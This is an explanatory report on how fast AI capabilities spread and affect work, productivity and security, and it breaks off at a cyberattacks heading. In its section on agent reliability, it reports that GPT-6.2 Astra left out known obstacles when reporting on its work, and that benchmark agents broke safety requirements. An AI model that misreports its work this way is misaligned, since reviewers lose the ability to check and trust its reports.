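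*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from One Useful Thing, describes two experiments with Fable 5.2 that show the importance of quick feedback. In the first, the model worked from a single prompt to figure out how to control a small keyboard that had no public instructions, and wrote six games for it. The keys either lit up correctly or didn't, so the model could find its mistakes within seconds. In the second, it was told to start a business that would earn $20,000 in a year. It screened 22 ideas, read public meeting agendas from 201 local governments, and produced the first issues of a newsletter for equipment sales staff. The model did a lot of competent work, but only customers can show whether the business is any good, and that takes months.

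Quick feedback isn't always enough for agents to make much progress. METR tested them on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which a training run takes under two minutes. METR's very uncertain estimate is that human contributors need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. With up to $10,000 per attempt, GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that agents were cheaper than people only for budgets up to about $3,300 at best. People had already made about 77 improvements by then, so the easy ideas were gone. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are also well behind today's best models.

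Agents also fail when they lack context. In most workplaces, some of the information a person needs is in colleagues' memories or past conversations. OpenAI's agents do well at troubleshooting the company's research systems, where the evidence is in logs and code. Several teams that used to hold help sessions for researchers saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. By contrast, agents in ShellBench overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5% of the relevant attempts. According to thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, users complain that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems and still misjudge what they wanted.

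The consequences of a mistake determine whether an unreliable agent is worth using. Suppose an agent has a 46% chance of completing a three-hour task, and the researcher can tell at once whether it has succeeded. The agent saves 83 minutes on average, so it is worth using if giving instructions and checking the result take less time than that. This helps explain why the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the company's public prices, even though the agents failed at most of the longer tasks.

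The calculation changes if the researcher might miss an error. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished often contains mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which makes checking slower. In ShellBench, about 10% of the attempts that produced the right result still broke a safety requirement, and agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of attempts at one task. Witkin points out that METR's older tasks seldom penalised errors like these, so a model could fail and try again.

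### Deployments with real stakes

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

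Those numbers are enough to catch common errors but not rare ones. If the system made a serious mistake with one patient in 200, reviewers would have a 61% chance of seeing none among the first 100 patients and an 8% chance of seeing none among the first 500. Utah can accept that risk because a wrong acne cream seldom does lasting harm. For a drug with dangerous side effects, 500 reviews would be much too few. The pilot shows that a regulator will let AI make some medical decisions alone, but only after restricting it to a narrow task where the likely mistakes are mild.

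Anthropic and its partner Theorem reduced human checking in another way. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. Such proofs used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

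A program checks each proof, so nobody has to trust or even read Claude's reasoning. People still have to decide whether the proof covers the right property. One proof concerns a library for building software for RISC-V chips. It shows that single-threaded test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once, and an engineer who overlooked those limits could rely on the library where it isn't safe.

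## What delays or hastens the effect of a new capability on society?

Even a reliable AI system changes little until people use it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and households, including the reorganising they must do to get much use from it.

### Reorganising work

Economists often compare AI with the electric motor. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, Thomas Edison built power stations in Manhattan and London in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machines about two years later. But *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that in 1899 motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The share took roughly two more decades to reach half. By 1929 it was about 78% (Devine, 1983).

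A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a steel shaft running the length of the building. Belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Many owners first replaced the engine with one big electric motor and kept the shaft, which saved them little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of along the shaft, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this required a new layout, often a new building, and workers who could make more decisions. An owner whose old factory still made money had good reason to wait until it wore out.

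In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), David and Wright date the surge in American manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War, when the new kind of factory spread. Those factories needed less capital as well as less labour.

Forty years is a poor forecast for AI, because part of the delay came from building power stations and wires. The early pace was also a poor guide to the later one. Motors gained less than five percentage points in their first 15 years or so and about 45 in the next 20. The history is more useful as a lesson in how the first users fitted the new technology into the old process and gained little. Fortune's *AI adoption at scale is hard look at India* (2025) describes companies doing the same with AI, adding it to existing workflows without changing how they make decisions.

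### Investment that the statistics miss

Reorganisation takes working time, and official statistics mostly don't count the result as an investment. Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a year. The firm then has ten of them redesign the work around AI, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten are building something valuable. When they finish, they return to production, and the 100 employees make 120 units a year. Measured productivity rises by a third, from 90 to 120, although the new method is only 20% better than the old one.

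The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve. They estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% higher than the official figure if the statistics had counted the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software.

Weak productivity figures therefore don't prove that AI is having no effect, but they would look the same if firms were spending heavily on AI and getting nothing for it. To tell the two cases apart, economists need direct evidence of the investment, such as the staff time spent redesigning work, and eventually a rise in output.

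### Liability and regulation

Organisations that have to pay for a system's mistakes have another reason to wait. Suppose an AI system saves a hospital $50 on each scan it reads, but a serious mistake that a doctor would have avoided costs $1 million in compensation. The system is worth using only if it makes fewer than one such mistake in 20,000 scans. To be 95% confident of that, the hospital would need about 60,000 scans without such a mistake. The system might be safe enough from the start, but nobody would know until then, and a new version might need the same testing.

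*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none uses a transformer. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason newer methods haven't been adopted, because complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so in the tests the tool was partly relying on the doctor's diagnosis.

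These barriers apply to particular tasks more than to whole professions. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey said they used AI, but this included having it write up dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Those figures are old, but doctors still take much less legal risk when they use AI for notes than for a diagnosis.

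Clear rules can also speed up adoption. Fortune argues that technologies stall when individual employees or isolated teams carry the liability, and spread when institutions decide who is responsible. For example, Utah fixed the list of drugs and the number of cases doctors must review in its pilot of AI prescriptions for acne. This allowed a use that a cautious clinic might never have tried on its own.

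### Steps that stay human

Suppose a process takes ten days, and AI speeds up eight days of that work tenfold. That work now takes 0.8 days, but the other two days remain, so the process takes 2.8 days and is 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the process would still take two days and be only five times faster.

| Share of the time that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI is instant |
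|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) applies this reasoning to the whole economy. He calls the steps that hold everything else back "weak links". For example, computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that economic growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. The table shows why the large gains come late. When AI is 100 times faster, raising its share of the work from 50% to 80% makes the process about 2.4 times as fast, but raising it from 95% to 99% makes the process three times as fast.

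Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. By the same arithmetic, if software became unlimited and everything else stayed as scarce as before, the country would be only about 2% richer. This probably understates the gain, because people would find ways to use free software in place of things that are still expensive.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models American growth. In the model, machines' productivity at a given task has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than workers'. Much of the benefit of automating a task therefore comes after the task is automated, as the machine keeps improving. Over 20 years, a gap of three points a year multiplies the machine's productivity relative to the worker's by about 1.8.

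Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) uses Jones's arguments to predict modest effects on growth even if AI's abilities keep improving very fast. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links, and quotes a forecast from Jones and Tonetti's paper that output will be 4% higher by 2040. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by then. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects at least 30%, because machines would take over the remaining tasks sooner. Both sides can accept the arithmetic, but they differ mainly in how soon they expect machines to take over the last human steps.

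Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, describe much office work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". They argue that AI shrinks the middle layer, but that better AI alone won't remove the other two, in which people decide what to make and take responsibility for delivering it. They use software engineering as a test because AI is most capable there, adoption has been very fast and few regulations stand in the way. If AI doesn't cause mass layoffs among programmers, they reason, most other professions are even safer.

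However, the human steps can get shorter or longer. A team may spend a day discussing a plan because a mistake would waste two weeks of work. If AI can redo the work in an hour, a short conversation may be enough. In the ten-day example, halving the human time raises the speed-up from 3.6 to 5.6. But somebody also has to check what AI produces, and if that adds a day to the original human time, the speed-up falls from 3.6 to 2.6.

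### Acemoglu's calculation

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise American total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) over ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical reply, points out that his complicated model leads to a very simple formula: the share of GDP from the affected tasks multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

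Acemoglu started from a 2023 study suggesting that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by their share of the economy. A second study found that automation would pay for itself in only 23% of such cases. Multiplying the two figures gives 4.6% of the economy.

Acemoglu estimated the cost saving from two early experiments with AI assistants, one in customer service and one in writing, which together suggested that AI reduced labour costs by about 27%. Labour makes up about 53% of the cost of the affected tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying this by 4.6% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to about 0.53%, because the experiments had tested tasks that are easy to learn and AI would help less with harder ones.

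Acemoglu's formula uses the same reasoning as the ten-day example. If AI lowers the cost of a share s of the work by a fraction c, the total cost falls from 1 to 1 − sc and productivity rises from 1 to 1/(1 − sc). When sc is tiny, the gain is almost exactly sc, which is the formula's estimate. The formula greatly understates very large effects. In the ten-day example, s is 0.8 and c is 0.9, so the formula gives a gain of 72%, but the actual gain is 257%.

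Later AI systems have cast doubt on all three estimates of what AI can do. The 20% figure described the chatbots of 2023, which could not operate a computer or work on a task for hours. Current systems can do both, although not reliably. The 27% saving came from people using early assistants. An agent that does most of a task could save more, but it could also save less, since people have to find and fix its mistakes.

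The 23% figure looks the most out of date. It came from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, some of whom summarise it in Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*. The researchers assumed that firms would need to pay for expensive "last mile" customisation, which is worthwhile only if the system does enough work. In one example, a bakery with five bakers could save about $14,000 a year by using cameras to check its ingredients, far less than a custom system would cost. Today the bakery could send photographs to a general-purpose model and pay for each use, which would cost much less. It would still have to connect the model to its other equipment and decide what to do when the model was wrong.

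The next table changes the three inputs one after another. The new values are only illustrations.

| Inputs | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 0.66% |
| Automation pays for itself in 50% of cases | 1.4% |
| AI can also help with 40% of tasks | 2.9% |
| Labour savings are also 50% | 5.3% |

The estimate in the last row is eight times Acemoglu's but still only about half a per cent a year. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applied the same method to evidence from later studies and projected a gain of 1.5% by 2035. Updating the inputs therefore raises the estimate a lot, but not to anything like the scale of an industrial revolution.

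A much larger result would require automating nearly everything or counting effects that the formula omits. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claimed to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but left out the most important ways AI could affect it. The formula measures savings on things that people already make, but not, for example, gains from faster scientific research. Acemoglu thought such effects were unlikely to matter much within ten years. That was a reasonable guess in 2024, but AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 make it less safe. Even so, a new theorem can take many years to affect production.

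### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will change society slowly. They call AI a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, so they expect its effects to be large but to take decades.

The essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates four stages from an invention to its effects on society. Narayanan's slides of the same title use programming as an example. Researchers first invent a method, such as large language models. Companies then turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters use the product to make simple apps. Finally, society adapts, perhaps by making software to suit each person.

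Different things can slow each stage. Product development can be slow when mistakes could do serious harm. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess in a few hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers had to make each version safe before they could test it on more roads. Adoption takes time because people have to learn what a product is good for. In the last stage, organisations and laws have to change, which may require many people to agree. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

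The essay also argues that AI won't take over all work at any particular moment. As AI makes a task cheap, the task becomes a smaller part of the economy, and people move on to tasks that machines can't yet do. In competitive fields, higher productivity may not benefit anyone. If both sides in a lawsuit can write ten times as many documents, each has more to read and neither is more likely to win.

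In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restated the core of the argument, which is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that many of the limits on it are outside the technology, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor called this a very weak claim, almost a tautology. But it doesn't imply that change will take decades. Someone could accept that AI has effects only when people use it and still expect them to use it for most things within five years. The prediction of decades depends on how quickly earlier technologies spread and on whether AI will be similar.

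The guide added in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. By July 2026 this exception had become part of the main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, but said he was "not losing sleep" over that possibility. *At a glance*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, lists an August essay that uses two case studies to argue that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

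The exception is hard to reconcile with the original essay, which said its argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. Self-improvement shouldn't matter much if the limits are outside the technology. If it does matter, the thesis depends partly on how capable AI becomes, and METR's evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic counts against the thesis.

### Why AI could spread faster

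Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, answered the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) makes some of the same points with another year of evidence. Critics give several reasons to think AI will spread faster than electricity did.

AI could spread faster than electricity did, partly because it arrives over existing networks. A factory owner in 1890 needed a power supply, motors and wiring to use electricity, while an office worker today needs only a web browser to use AI. Companies can also deliver an improved model to every customer on the same day.

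In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access isn't the same as use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but doubling that apparently took about another year. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think instant access has sped up diffusion only slightly.

The second example also supports the critics, however. The use of reasoning models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically. Users had failed for a year to develop the habit of choosing it themselves, and a single update made that habit unnecessary. Software companies can remove such barriers for all their customers at once, which no maker of electric motors could do, but they can't remove a hospital's rules about who signs a prescription.

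AI may also help with its own adoption. Much of the cost of introducing new software comes from connecting it to old systems, moving data, writing instructions and training staff, and AI can now do some of this work. Claude Fable 5 took one day to make its change to Stripe's codebase, a kind of job that often delays a company's reorganisation by months.

Weak links also limit how quickly society adopts a new capability. Suppose adoption would normally take ten years, with eight spent on technical work and two on negotiation and approval. If AI makes the technical work ten times faster, adoption takes 2.8 years, which is much shorter but far from instant. If negotiation and approval instead take eight of the ten years, the same speedup saves only 1.8 years.

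A third possibility is a system that replaces a whole remote worker. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that such a system would be much easier to introduce than a chatbot. A chatbot does parts of many people's jobs, so a manager has to redesign those jobs to benefit from it. Companies already know how to hire someone who works through email, video calls and shared files, and they could give an AI worker the same accounts and instructions. In the ten-day example, a system that did every step ten times faster would finish in one day instead of 2.8, because it would not have to wait for anyone else.

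This is the strongest of the three arguments, but it depends on a system that doesn't exist yet. Current agents fail at many longer tasks and often lack knowledge that colleagues take for granted. Even a capable AI worker would have to deal with human customers, courts and suppliers, who would not work faster. An employer would also need to know who was responsible when the AI worker made a serious mistake. And if every company wanted such workers at once, a shortage of chips to run them could cause a new delay.

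Competition could reduce the need for existing firms to reorganise. A new company can design its work around AI from the start, just as the builder of a new factory could give every machine its own motor. If it can offer the same service for half the price, customers may switch long before its older rivals have changed. This happens faster in software or marketing, where it is easy to start a company, than in banking or medicine, where a new company needs licences and people's trust.

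### Harms that need no adoption by the victim

Slow adoption protects people from a dangerous capability only if they have to use it themselves to be harmed. Someone using AI can still attack a hospital that has never adopted it.

Jones points out that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks. A chain works only if all its links hold, so breaking one can do great damage. For example, someone could use an AI system that is superhuman at software engineering to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

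A small improvement in attackers' abilities can greatly increase their chance of breaking into an organisation. Suppose an organisation has 100 computer systems, and an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into each. If success at one system doesn't affect the chances at another, the chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If AI raises the chance for each system to 3%, the overall chance rises to 95%.

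Attackers also avoid most of the usual causes of delay. They don't seek a regulator's approval or compensate anyone for mistakes, and they often lose little when an attempt fails. Defenders face delays even if AI finds a flaw and writes a fix in a day, because thousands of organisations then have to test the fix and install it without interrupting their work.

Criminals have weak links too, though. They have to choose victims, negotiate ransoms and move stolen money without getting caught, and faster hacking doesn't remove those steps. AI may therefore increase break-ins faster than it increases criminals' profits. An attacker who only wants to cause damage has fewer such steps.

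### Rapid progress on easily checked tasks

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow AI capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Narrow capabilities alone are enough for AI to speed up its own development. Most arguments about diffusion treat the two as a single quantity.

That acceleration sustains itself if the feedback from better algorithms to further improvements has a total strength above 1. Even then, broad capabilities might not accelerate, because better algorithms may affect them less over time. Suppose the feedback strength is 1.2, but each 1% improvement in algorithms weakens their effect on broad capabilities by 0.3%. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3, or 0.9, which is below 1. By the time algorithms were ten times as efficient, they would be improving about 1.6 times as fast as at the start,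 but broad capabilities only 0.8 times as fast.

The effect might weaken because AI has few examples to learn from in work that software can't check, such as running a difficult meeting or judging a business plan. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest progress in software, games, mathematics and similar fields. AI might solve old mathematical puzzles and make discoveries in computational chemistry that lead to new materials, while work in messier fields changes slowly. In 2026, AI proved famous conjectures but often failed at everyday errands, which fits this description. But this doesn't show that the gap will last, since AI was always likely to succeed at mathematics first.

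Narrow progress could also become broad quite suddenly. An AI system set the narrow task of raising its own benchmark scores might find a way to learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use. It could then pick up a company's unwritten habits as a new employee does, and a shortage of examples would matter much less.

Even narrow progress could have serious consequences. A company or government with a small technical lead could end up with far more capable systems than anyone else, and legislatures and regulators would have less time to respond. Attackers can easily tell whether they have broken into a computer system, so an acceleration limited to tasks with easily checked results could make cyberattacks more dangerous well before it did much for hospitals or schools.

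## What effects has AI had on work, output and security so far?

Programmers adopted AI earlier and use it more heavily than most other workers, and their software records each step of their work. Researchers can therefore trace how much of a gain on one task remains when the product reaches users.

### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company would measure output by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues have accepted. It paid for the AI tools and put no limit on their use.

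In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tracked 802 developers at one company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests the average active developer opened each month more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

AI may not have caused all of that increase, because the company was also pressing everyone to produce more. He and his colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among other developers at the company whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, which is about half of the doubling on a logarithmic scale. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with further use.

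Two stricter methods, which compare each new user only with colleagues who haven't started yet, gave gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. These methods treat the company's rapid rise in early 2026 as unrelated to AI, so they probably underestimate the gains.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. This difference matters for banks, airlines and governments, which depend on software that is decades old.

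The extra code also had to pass review by other developers. The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work, and the share they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

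Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, which suggests that quality did not fall sharply. But that measure only covers faults that somebody notices soon. Code that is hard to maintain, or that no employee understands, may cause trouble only years later.

### From code to products that people use

Pull request counts can't show whether customers got more or better software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work beyond pull requests, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared how the two developers' output changed over the next 30 weeks.

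Autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and produced only 30% more releases, the finished versions that users can install.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to weak links, such as people having to check changes and decide what is ready to publish. They fitted a constant-elasticity formula to the figures for autocomplete and got an elasticity of 0.25, which means that human work and the output of the previous stage are very poor substitutes. If human work stays the same, the output of each stage is

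Y = [0.75 × U^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

Here U is the output of the previous stage, and both U and the formula's result are relative to their levels without AI. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts 1.54 times as many changed files. Using 1.54 as the next U gives 1.30 times as many commits, and so on.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured gain | Autocomplete, predicted gain | Agents working alongside the programmer, measured gain |
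|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | Starting point | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% |

By this formula, even unlimited code could raise the number of changed files by only 59%. Agents raised it by 187%, so they must also be doing some of the work people used to do at later stages. As agents improve, the human bottleneck moves closer to the finished product, and more of the gain should reach that product.

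The figures may be somewhat too high, because people often adopt a new tool when they are about to do more work. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a 23% rise in commits, about a fifth of the rise for agents.

They also counted new products in app stores. Apple's store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. Yet total use of each month's new products in their first three months did not rise in any of the stores. In Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

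Demirer and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the extra apps have brought consumers no noticeable benefit, not even a better choice of apps. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, a third more apps would still have at least ten ratings. People have limited time for new apps, so total use is a poor measure of how much better the apps have become. App stores also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which is most of what many programmers write.

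### What firms report

Executives in most other industries have noticed little change. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, about nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years.

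NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* surveyed the executives between November 2025 and January 2026, so their answers cover mostly chatbots and very little of the agents that spread in 2026. Executives may also fail to notice a 1% gain, because a good or bad month of sales can easily hide it. The executives expected that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

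A later survey of executives at American firms, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), found somewhat more optimism. The executives reported positive effects on productivity, especially in finance and highly skilled services. Measured gains were smaller than the ones they perceived, as with the programmers in METR's trial who believed AI had sped them up.

Even the share of firms that use AI is uncertain. In the four-country survey, it was 78% for the United States, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. But *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports about 18% at the end of 2025, based on the Census Bureau's business survey.

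Firm size probably explains much of the difference. Suppose an economy has 90 firms with five employees each and ten with 500 each. If all the large firms and eight of the small ones use AI, 18% of firms use it, but they employ 92% of the workers. The wording of the question matters too, since an executive can answer yes if just one employee drafts emails with a chatbot.

The surveys are more consistent on how much firms use AI. Baslandze and colleagues call adoption widespread but shallow. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), similarly finds that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

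### Jobs

The best-known evidence that AI has reduced employment comes from a 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, often called "Canaries in the Coal Mine". They used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare occupations that AI can affect greatly, such as programming and customer service, with those it can hardly affect. After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed, even when the researchers compared jobs within the same firm. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

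In a 2025 study, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records. Workers who used chatbots said they saved about 3% of their time, but their pay and hours changed in the same way as those of other workers. The first version of the study ruled out average effects larger than about 1%.

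Both results could be right. Suppose 8% of the people in an occupation are aged 22 to 25, and their employment falls by 13% while everyone else's stays the same. Employment in the whole occupation then falls by about 1%, which the Danish study could barely have detected. The study also compared people who already had jobs. If a firm responds to AI by hiring fewer graduates, the comparison leaves out the people it would otherwise have hired.

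The American study has a different weakness, which is that it measured how exposed each occupation was to AI but not which firms or workers used it. Technology companies had hired unusually many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Comparing jobs within the same firm removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole firm equally, but not of one that hits its junior programmers harder than its other staff. Hiring in general was also weak for part of the period. Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) said in a speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, that American job creation had been close to zero over the previous year. When firms stop hiring, people looking for their first job suffer most, even if AI plays no part.

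Newer evidence hasn't settled how much of the decline AI caused. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, found evidence of some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. They describe the effects on the overall labour market as small and somewhat mixed, and expect most of the change is still to come. The Danish data end in 2024, before firms had agents that could complete whole tasks, so they can't show whether there is still no effect.

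### Building data centres and using AI

AI affects economic output in two ways. Building data centres adds to GDP even if nobody uses them, because builders and suppliers earn money for the work. Using AI adds to output only if it helps people produce more or better things.

In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to estimate the effect of data-centre construction on GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About 75% of this extra spending went on imports. When an American company buys a $30,000 chip from Taiwan, the statistics add $30,000 to investment and subtract $30,000 for imports, so GDP doesn't change. The remaining quarter, about 0.3% of GDP, paid for American production. After allowing for knock-on effects and higher interest rates,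 Furman still found that GDP was about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the boom.

The rise in share prices added about as much again, because people who own shares in AI companies became richer and spent more. This brought the total effect to about 0.6% of GDP and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) cites a larger estimate, that rising wealth of all kinds accounted for about half of the growth in American consumption in 2025. The gain from higher share prices could disappear quickly if those prices fell.

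Earlier figures disagree mostly because they treat imports differently. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports that estimates of AI investment's share of American growth in 2025 ranged from zero to 92%. The economist Ernie Tedeschi calculated that spending on computers contributed 1.7 percentage points of the 2% annualised growth in the first quarter of 2026, but only 0.4 points excluding imports, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy*.

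Data centres may also have displaced some other investment. Furman notes that private investment apart from computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Carollo and colleagues find that the boom's demand for memory chips and other equipment pushed prices up enough to raise overall inflation, so even people who never use AI pay higher prices.

Furman's estimate leaves out any gain from using AI, and he describes the signs of such a gain so far as "debatable and not large". American labour productivity has been growing by roughly 2.5% a year, which is fast by recent standards. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, reads an upward revision to the data in March 2026 as a sign that AI is starting to help.

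CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reaches the opposite conclusion, finding no technology boom after adjusting for how intensively firms use their existing staff and machines. When demand is strong, firms use both more intensively, so output per hour rises without any new technology. Carollo and colleagues add that productivity growth mostly picked up before generative AI had spread. This timing seriously weakens Imas's interpretation, although AI could still have contributed to the most recent growth.

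Research on programmers gives a sense of how much AI could add to GDP. Software is only about 2% of American GDP, so 30% more releases would raise GDP by about 0.6% if each release were worth as much as before. Evidence from app stores suggests that the extra releases are worth much less.

### Cyberattacks

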